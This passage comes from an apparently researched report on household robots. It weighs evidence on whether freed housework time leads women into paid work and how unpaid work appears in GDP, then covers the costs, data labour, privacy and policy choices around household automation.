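Hertog and colleagues call their results an upper bound. People stay out of work for many reasons besides housework, including illness and a lack of suitable jobs, but in the simulation everyone with enough free hours gets a job. The simulation also keeps the earlier assumptions that every household uses the machines and that workplace scores apply to homes. Many Japanese women could find only part-time or fixed-term jobs. Among women aged 40 to 44, those in such jobs earn around 30% less a year than regular employees, so some women may decide that a job wouldn't pay enough to justify the price of a robot.

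However, the simulation gives an upper bound only on the number of new workers. It leaves out women who already work part-time and might work longer hours if they had less to do at home. This omission could be large in Japan, where women often choose part-time jobs because of domestic responsibilities.

### Whether appliances brought women into paid work

American wives took jobs in large numbers in the same decades of the twentieth century that household appliances spread, so the period can help test whether people use freed time for paid work. The best-known argument that appliances were a major cause of this change is *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005). It uses a mathematical model of an economy in which each couple decides when to buy appliances and whether the wife takes a paid job. In the model, appliance prices fall by 8.3% a year and women's pay rises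 from 48% to 59% of men's, roughly as happened between 1900 and 1980.

In the model, the share of married women with jobs eventually rises from zero to 51%. Appliances alone produce 28 percentage points of this rise, and the smaller pay gap alone produces 10. The other 13 points require both changes, because a woman with 58 hours of housework a week can't respond much to a better wage. If women's pay rises from 45% to 65% of men's, the share of married women with jobs rises from 0% to 20% without appliances and from 22% to 61% with them. So household robots might raise women's employment more in a country where women can find well-paid jobs.

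This is a simulation, so it shows that appliances could have had such an effect, not that they did. Its main assumption is also very generous about how much time appliances save. In the model, a household that buys them cuts its housework from 58 hours a week to 18. Ramey estimates that women's weekly hours, including childcare and shopping, fell by only about 18 over the whole century. The model also assumes that women do all the housework, so men's share cannot change.

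Greenwood and colleagues cite a direct measurement from a study of 12 farm wives in 1945–46. One of them, Mrs Verett, needed about eight and a half hours to wash and iron a 38-pound load the old way and under two and a half with electric equipment. These figures show the time saved per load, but they don't show how many loads she washed afterwards.

Studies that use real employment data mostly find smaller effects. *Assessing the "Engines of Liberation"* (Cavalcanti and Tavares, 2008) compared appliance prices and women's employment across rich countries from 1975 to 1999. It estimates that cheaper appliances explain about 10–15% of the rise in British women's participation in the labour market.

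A correlation between appliances and jobs could also arise because women with jobs have more money to spend on washing machines and less time to wash by hand, as Ideas for India points out. Lugauer, León and Coen-Pirani tried to rule this out with American census records from 1960 and 1970. They predicted whether a married woman owned an appliance from how many single women in her state owned one, and found that appliances did help to bring wives into work. Between those years, the share of wives with jobs rose from 33% to 43%, and ownership of washers, dryers and freezers rose from 11% to 28%. A general increase in jobs for women can't easily explain this finding, because single women's employment hardly changed. The method could still give a misleading result if, for example, employers in the states where appliances spread fastest also became more willing to hire wives.

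The effect of household equipment on women's employment seems to depend on the type of equipment. In *Household Technology*, Cardia (2007) used census data from about 3,000 American counties in 1940 and 1950. The share of homes with a modern refrigerator rose from 44% to 80%, but outside the South this had no significant effect on women's employment. Indoor plumbing was associated with higher employment among women. Cardia suggests that families without a refrigerator could manage with an icebox and daily milk deliveries, whereas families without plumbing had few alternatives to heavy work. If this is right, a robot's effect would depend on what it replaces. A laundry robot would probably save less time for a woman who already has a washer and dryer than the first washing machine saved for a woman who had washed by hand.

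Electricity also changed workplaces, which makes its effects at home hard to isolate. Vidart argues in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* that it drew American women into work by creating jobs for skilled women. In Vidart's model, this explains a quarter of the rise in women's participation in the workforce between 1880 and 1940, without relying on household appliances. In Lewis's model, by contrast, from *The short-run and long-run effects of household technological change* (2013), better household equipment may not lead the mother to take a job, but it leads parents to invest more in their daughters' education, and the daughters are then more likely to have jobs.

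Other economists emphasize wages. Buttet and Dolar (2014), *Engines of liberation redux when home appliances prices are endogenous*, attributes half of the rise in wives' employment during the 1960s to rising pay for both sexes, which let families afford appliances that freed women's time. The model in Cardia and Gomme (2018), *Market Work, Housework and Childcare*, includes the time that children need, unlike the one in *Engines of Liberation*. In it, women's higher relative pay explains much of the increase in their paid work since the 1960s, while changes in the price of appliances have a negligible effect. Cheaper daycare also leads to more paid work. These results fit the simulation for Britain and Japan, where small children keep women from gaining enough hours for a job even if machines do the cleaning well.

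Appliances therefore probably helped women into paid work, but the claim that they caused most of the change depends on a model that assumes they saved a great deal of time. The effect seems to have been greatest where a machine removed heavy work that had no easy substitute and where women could earn a decent wage.

A more recent comparison is Belgium, where the government subsidizes households that pay for domestic help. For a family, a subsidized cleaner is much like a good cleaning robot. Hertog and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raz-Yurovich and Marx, which found that the scheme's effect on women's employment varied with their skills. A rise in women's employment would be hard to interpret by itself, because the subsidy also creates jobs for cleaners, many of whom are presumably women. A robot would free the customer's time without creating those jobs. According to Hertog and colleagues,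 nobody had studied how men respond to such a scheme.

### Where the hours went

None of these studies directly measures how much of each freed hour people spend on paid work, which is the input the employment simulation most needs. Time diaries give a rough idea. *The Gender Division of Work across Countries* (Gottlieb, Doss and colleagues, 2026) compiles 7.4 million diaries from 50 countries. The table shows how married women's weekly hours changed in three of those countries. Market work includes commuting, and care includes volunteering.

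| Change in weekly hours, married women aged 15–64 | Housework | Care | Market work | All work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1965–2021 | −11.0 | +0.8 | +10.5 | +0.3 |
| France, 1999–2009 | −5.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −4.6 |
| South Korea, 1999–2009 | −2.7 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −3.7 |

In the United States, wives' time in paid work rose by almost exactly as much as their time on housework fell. In France and South Korea, nearly all the time wives no longer spent on housework went to something other than paid work. These averages can't show why housework fell, or whether the women who did less of it were the ones who took jobs. But they are a good reason not to assume that less housework leads to more paid work everywhere.

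Between 1965 and 2021, American husbands' market work fell from 51.4 hours a week to 39.1, while their housework doubled from 7.7 hours to 15.5 and their care work rose from 2.9 to 5.5. Adding husbands' and wives' averages gives 53.8 hours of unpaid work a week per couple in 1965 and 54.0 in 2021. Wives' share fell from 80% to 61% because husbands did about ten hours more and wives about ten hours less, with no fall in the total. The pandemic may have affected the 2021 figures, and the people who marry have changed since 1965, but machines alone seem unlikely to have produced this pattern.

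Gottlieb and colleagues attribute most of the American change to the shrinking pay gap. They find that pay and home technology explain little of the difference between countries. About 60% of the variation in how couples divide work comes from gender wedges, their term for anything other than pay that makes a type of work more costly or unpleasant for one sex. Examples include social norms, harassment at work and tax rules. In India, for instance, the pay gap narrowed between 1998 and 2019, but wives' market work fell from 21.3 hours a week to 12.0.

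They separate technology from norms by looking at both spouses. In their model, better appliances change a couple's total housework, while norms change who does it. This is sensible, but it assumes that appliances don't themselves affect the division. If only women do the laundry, a washing machine saves only women's time and changes the division directly. The wedges that represent norms in the model also include whatever it leaves out, so they can't be read as a measurement of norms, although they are larger in countries with more discriminatory laws.

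### Five expectations for the freed time

In the halving calculation, women save more minutes than men, but their share of the work stays the same. This only partly supports the most optimistic expectation, that automation will bring more equality because women have more hours to gain. For women's share to fall, machines would have to take over mainly tasks that women do, or men would have to do more of what is left, as American husbands did.

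People could also spend the saved hours on leisure. Hertog and her co-authors write in The Conversation that people may prefer to use the time to study, rest or sleep. The French and South Korean figures are consistent with this. If a forecast measures success only by the number of new workers, an extra hour of sleep counts as a failure, even though a tired parent may want the sleep more than a job.

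Families may instead raise their standards, as they did when they began washing more clothes. In a University of Notre Dame article about the census study, Lugauer compares appliances to faster transport, which has led people to travel further without spending less time travelling. He thinks it is unclear whether women spent less time on household work, even though his study found that appliances helped them get jobs.

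The saved time could also go to children, as some of it did in the twentieth century. Daminger links that increase to smaller families and rising inequality, which raised what people expected of parents. Gottlieb and colleagues found that, in homes with a child under 5, married women do more care in rich countries (21.8 hours a week) than in poor ones (15.4). But fathers may account for much of any increase, since in the American figures husbands' care work rose by 2.6 hours a week and wives' by only 0.8. Parents also don't seem set on a fixed amount of childcare. In Cardia and Gomme's model, cheaper daycare substantially reduces the time parents spend mainly on looking after their children.

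The most pessimistic expectation is that better tools will make women's traditional role easier to bear and so help to preserve it. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has made this argument about Japan, where official visions of the robot-equipped home still feature a conventional family with the wife in charge of the household. In the halving calculation, a Japanese woman would gain almost two and a half hours a day and still do 85% of the work. If her husband then felt there was nothing left to argue about, the division might last longer than it would have without the robot. But she could also use those hours to earn her own money, which would probably give her more say at home.

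### Evidence that would tell them apart

More than one of these expectations could come true in the same home, so robot sales and women's employment rates won't be enough to distinguish them. A better test would be a randomized trial like the one suggested for AI assistants, but with household robots and diaries from both partners. If families raise their standards, the diaries will show little change in time spent on housework, but the number of meals and loads of laundry will rise. If they put the time into their children, minutes of childcare will rise. If the wife keeps her role after the robot arrives, both partners' hours will fall by a similar percentage, and she will be the one who empties it and calls for repairs.

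Giving a third group a human cleaner for the same number of hours would help. If wives with a cleaner took jobs and wives with a robot didn't, the robot probably needs too much attention, or saves time in stretches too short to use.

Effects on employment would be much harder to detect than effects on housework. If robots raised the share of wives with jobs from 70% to 72%, a trial would need roughly 8,000 couples in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. The couples would also need time to look for work and arrange childcare, so a trial of a few months could miss the change. And if Lewis is right about daughters, some of the effect would appear only when the children in these homes grow up.

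## Who would pay for, own and operate household automation

Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, includes the rent a family pays for a cleaning robot but not the cleaning the family does itself. Renting a robot to clean the kitchen therefore raises GDP even if the kitchen is no cleaner than before, so GDP is a poor guide to whether household automation is worth paying for. A better guide is the cost of each hour saved, including the cost of paying the people who steer and train the robots.

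### Unpaid work in national accounts

Most countries calculate GDP according to the System of National Accounts, an international handbook from the United Nations. In the draft of its 2025 edition, GDP includes goods that households make for themselves but excludes most services, so growing tomatoes at home adds to GDP but cooking them doesn't. The System of National Accounts gives two main reasons for excluding these services. Estimates of their value would be so large that they could hide what is happening in markets, and everyone who cooked their own dinner would count as self-employed, which would make unemployment almost impossible by definition.

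The US Bureau of Economic Analysis page *Household Production Economic Statistics* gives a simpler reason for leaving unpaid work out of GDP, which is that no market transaction records it. That can't be the whole explanation, because GDP includes estimated rent for owner-occupied homes. The United Nations draft also calls the omission a significant limitation and encourages countries to publish separate accounts of unpaid work.

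Statisticians who compile these accounts use two methods:

*value by inputs = (hours of work × hourly wage) + cost of using household equipment*

*value by output = (amount of the service × market price) − goods and services used up*

*Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) uses the input method. Its tables put American unpaid work at about $5.6 trillion in 2024, which is about 19% of ordinary GDP, or 16% of a GDP extended to include it. In Britain, the ONS put unpaid household services at £1.5 trillion in 2024, or 52% of GDP, and provisionally at £1.6 trillion in 2025.

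Most of this gap must come from the methods, because British people don't do nearly three times as much unpaid work as Americans. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) values transport alone at £458 billion, partly using taxi prices, and includes people driving themselves. Its estimates also changed when it revised which goods count as inputs. A release from before the revision gave £1.7 trillion, or 61% of GDP, for 2023.

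Suppose a family pays $499 a month for a robot that saves an hour of housework a day, and statisticians value that hour at $20. The family pays $5,988 a year to save 365 hours of housework, worth $7,300. The table covers the case where the whole service is produced domestically and the family would otherwise have saved the money.

| Method for unpaid work | Change in GDP | Change in unpaid output | Change in the total |
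|---|---|---|---|
| By inputs | +$5,988 | −$7,300 | −$1,312 |
| By output | +$5,988 | −$5,988 | $0 |

The family has the same amount of housework done in every case, but GDP shows growth, the input method shows a loss, and the output method shows no change. None of these measures includes the family's main benefit, 365 hours to use as it likes. GDP rises again if somebody spends those hours in a paid job, but not if they sleep. GDP would rise by less if the robot were imported or steered by a foreign operator.

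If a household buys a $20,000 robot outright, ordinary accounts treat the purchase as consumption in that year. The extended accounts described in the United Nations' *Measuring well-being* treat it as an investment that provides services for years, like a machine in a factory.

The Office for National Statistics counts a trip in a self-driving car as unpaid work because somebody has to supervise the car. By the same logic, a parent who has to watch a robot fold towels is still doing unpaid work.

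### What a saved hour costs

At $499 a month, a robot that saves one hour a day costs about $16.60 per hour saved, and more if it saves less time. A robot that performed as in the tests described earlier would do roughly 17 to 27 minutes of a person's unpaid work a day. The table compares these cases, assuming that a robot bought for $20,000 lasts five years and needs no repairs.

| Time saved per day | Cost per hour, rented at $499 a month | Cost per hour, bought for $20,000 |
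|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | $59 | $39 |
| 27 minutes | $37 | $24 |
| 1 hour | $17 | $11 |
| 2 hours | $8 | $5.50 |

Households could hire a human cleaner instead. Gatsby says its price of $150 a visit roughly matches what cleaners charge in San Francisco. If a visit lasts three hours, the robot's $499 a month would buy about 10 hours of cleaning, or 20 minutes a day. The robot would have to save more time than that to be the better deal, and today's robots save close to 20 minutes. Where cleaners charge $25 an hour, it would have to save more than 40 minutes a day. A cleaner can also scrub the bathroom without supervision, but a robot is there every day and can pick up toys after dinner.

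Many families can afford neither a subscription nor a cleaner, so comparing the two is irrelevant to them. A subscription takes 20% of a household's income if it has $30,000 a year after tax, and 3% if it has $200,000. Someone who takes home $12 an hour also has little reason to pay $16.60 for an hour of free time, unless the housework is painful or impossible for them.

### Who would buy first, and the gap in free time

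The first buyers will probably be rich households, especially those with long working hours and small children. Some older and disabled people might also buy early, because they may otherwise have to hire a carer or move to a care home.

In The Conversation, the researchers who made the British and Japanese forecasts worry that expensive machines could widen the gap in free time between people on high and low incomes, because in most countries people on low incomes already do more housework.

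Suppose a poorer adult does three hours of unpaid work a day and a richer one does two, and a robot can halve either amount. If only the richer person has a robot, the gap grows from one hour to two. If both have one, the gap shrinks to half an hour, because the robot saves the poorer person more time. So if richer households get the robot first, it can widen the gap for its first ten years and then narrow it as poorer households get one too.

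The gap may widen less than this at first, because many rich households already pay a cleaner. Replacing the cleaner with a robot would save them money or give them a tidier home, but it would free up hardly any of their own time. The gap would grow most between middle-income people who can just afford a robot and people who can't.

Buying a robot also gives a household more control than renting one, because a rental company can raise the price or end the service. But a household that buys still depends on the company for software and, for now, for remote help.

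### Operators and people who film their chores

Household robots depend on a lot of paid human work. Tau Robotics employs an operator for each robot. According to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026), operators would also control NEO at first when it reached American homes, which 1X expected in late 2026. Other operators only produce training data. Fernando Flores, featured in the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), can spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it repeatedly pours a cup of coffee.

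Companies increasingly pay people to film their own work instead, which needs no robot. Figure's platform for this, Index, opened in August 2026 and had received 37.5 million clips by October. The Chinese article *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports that the platform's app had reached 112 countries. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the American startup Memories.ai recorded over a million hours in its platform's first month of testing, using cameras that people wear on the head, chest or wrist. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes men and women across India who film themselves doing domestic jobs.

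Pay for recording video of work can be very low. 易 interviewed a sewing worker in China whose factory pays her an extra 10 yuan an hour, about $1.50, to wear a camera while she works. One Chinese platform pays 20 yuan per hour of usable video, or up to 45 with bonuses, and charges 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the camera. At the base rate, someone who records three usable hours in a day keeps 21 to 41 yuan after the rental fee. If the platform accepts only one hour, the result ranges from a gain of 1 yuan to a loss of 19.

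Data of this general kind sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so the base rate is between 7% and 20% of the sale price. The rest isn't all profit, because the seller also has to pay for checking and labelling. But the person who films her cooking is paid only once for a recording that the company can use to train every later robot.

### Domestic workers

Robots could also take work from people who are paid to clean and provide care. Most domestic workers are women, and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2015 that about 11.5 million of the 67 million worldwide were international migrants. There is little sign so far that machines are replacing domestic workers, since American maids' wages have risen sharply even as the number of maids has fallen.

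Remote operation could change migrant cleaners' work before autonomous robots replace it. A woman who would have moved from Manila to San Francisco to clean houses could steer a robot from Manila instead. She could live with her children and wouldn't have to breathe cleaning fumes or live in an employer's home. But she would probably earn far less than a cleaner in San Francisco, and it might be unclear which country's labour law protected her.

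All of Tau's operators currently work in San Francisco. A company trying to cut its prices would have an obvious reason to hire operators abroad, although customers may be less willing to let a stranger in another country see into their homes.

### Cameras and recordings

A household robot needs cameras and may also need sensitive information. The Conversation gives the example of a cooking robot, which has to know about the family's allergies and illnesses. The important choices are whether the images leave the home, who can see them, and whether the company may keep them for training.

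Besides the video, Tau logs the layout of the home and every command the operator sends, according to PYMNTS, and its terms give it a perpetual, worldwide licence to use the recordings. It stores them indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion, but deleting a video does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

The robot may also film people other than the customer who accepts these terms, such as children, guests or an elderly parent. Shao notes that people who film their work can likewise capture colleagues and passers-by. A robot that helps someone wash would record much more intimate scenes than one that vacuums, and a person with dementia may be unable to consent.

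The recordings a robot makes while cleaning a home may be worth as much as the cleaning. In China, an hour of video filmed by a person sells for roughly $15 to $44, and recordings of a robot at work in a real home are scarcer. Tau charges $30 an hour for a visit. If companies charged less to customers who allow recording, richer households could more easily afford privacy. A fairer rule might be to keep recordings only when the customer separately agrees to their use in training, and to offer the same service to people who refuse.

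### Markets, public services, wages and human care

People who favour leaving household robots to the market expect them to go from luxury to standard equipment, as the washing machine did. In the model by Greenwood and colleagues, appliance prices fell by 8.3% a year. At that rate, the price of a $499 subscription would halve in eight years and reach $100 in nearly 19. If prices fell by 25% a year, it would reach $100 in under six years.

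This view assumes that robots will become reliable enough to work almost alone. Wages don't fall the way electronics prices do. If a robot needs ten minutes of help per hour from an operator who earns $20 an hour, each hour of robot work will cost at least $3.33, however cheap the hardware is. The market argument is strongest for cleaning and laundry, where forecasts are higher and customers can easily judge the result.

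Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek argue in *After Work* (2023) for communal care and high-quality public facilities, with free time as the goal. They observe that machines in private homes have often failed to reduce women's work. Angela Davis made a related proposal in *Women, Race and Class* (1981), in which teams of trained, well-paid workers would go from home to home with advanced cleaning machines.

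Sharing equipment makes it much cheaper for each household. A $20,000 robot that cleans eight flats a day costs each flat about $1.40 a day instead of $11, before wages and repairs. Shared services also depend less on optimistic forecasts, because a laundry can put its folding machine in a room built for it. However, many American families stopped using commercial laundries once they owned a washing machine, so a public service would have to be convenient enough to compete with a machine at home.

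Silvia Federici helped found the Wages for Housework campaign in the 1970s. She argued in *Wages Against Housework* (1975) that employers depend on women's unpaid work to feed and raise their workforce, and that demanding a wage for this work would make it visible and so easier to refuse. In later essays she doubted that machines could take over much care, because physical and emotional needs are too closely mixed.

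Federici's position is consistent with the low forecasts for childcare and with the history of women who stayed busy after they got appliances. It would hold even if the forecasts were much higher, because a woman could still be responsible for running the robots, and the robots could depend on other people's low-paid work. Paying for all unpaid work at Bridgman's valuation would cost nearly a fifth of American GDP, so the demand for wages would be hard to meet in full. Davis and other critics also objected that a wage could tie women more firmly to housework. The people in India who film their chores are among the few who get paid while doing their own housework, but the money is for the recordings and gives them no say over the machines trained on them.

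A fourth group would spend public money on human care, through better pay for care workers, paid leave and cheaper childcare. The National Partnership for Women & Families' *Americans’ Unpaid Caregiving Is Worth More Than $1 Trillion Each Year* (2026) calls caregiving undersupported and calculates that Americans average 234 hours of unpaid care a year, which in total would be worth over $1.1 trillion at the pay of professional care workers. Bridgman's tables put childcare and adult care at about $0.8 trillion in 2024, so the total depends on the method.

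This approach assumes that care will stay hard to automate, or that people will want a human carer even if it becomes easier. It also needs enough people to take the jobs, which is the difficulty in Japan. But it does less harm than waiting for robots if the forecasts are wrong. Well-trained carers can use care robots that improve faster than expected. If a government waits for robots and they come late, families will do the work unpaid until they arrive. A government could take this approach to care and still leave robot vacuums to the market.

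### Whether forecasts steer money and research

Robotics gives some support to Lehdonvirta and colleagues' argument that forecasts steer investment, because money buys the training data that improves robots. According to 易, Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 robot model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, and its average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. If a forecast persuades someone to pay for recordings, it could help bring about the automation it predicts.

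Companies are acting on high expectations. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video in two years, with the help of up to 600,000 people. Zheshang Securities, a Chinese broker, forecasts that the market for robot training data will reach 174 billion yuan (about $26 billion) in 2030. Robotics firms now spend over $100 million a year on real-world data from specialist suppliers, the head of a data company says, according to PYMNTS. The two figures may cover different things, and brokers have an interest in optimistic forecasts, but growth near that size would require heavy investment from people who believed in it.

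This evidence doesn't show that forecasts cause the spending. Investors and forecasters read the same news about better robots, so their optimism would rise together even if no investor read a forecast. The choice of chores is also some evidence against the expert panel having steered research. Its experts thought grocery shopping was easier to automate than laundry or cleaning, but Figure worked on towels, toys and beds. Software companies built shopping agents, but better language models are enough to explain that.

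Japan's support for care robots is the clearest case of expectations influencing public spending. Officials were responding to a forecast shortage of carers. Automation scores can't have played much part in the decision, because adult care was rated very hard to automate in the Japanese scores.

A better test would compare chores that engineers consider equally hard to automate but published forecasts rate differently, and check whether the chores rated more automatable then attract more funding. Researchers would need to know when each forecast appeared and how much companies spent on automating each chore before and after. Companies rarely publish spending in such detail, so the influence of forecasts on household robots is plausible but unmeasured.
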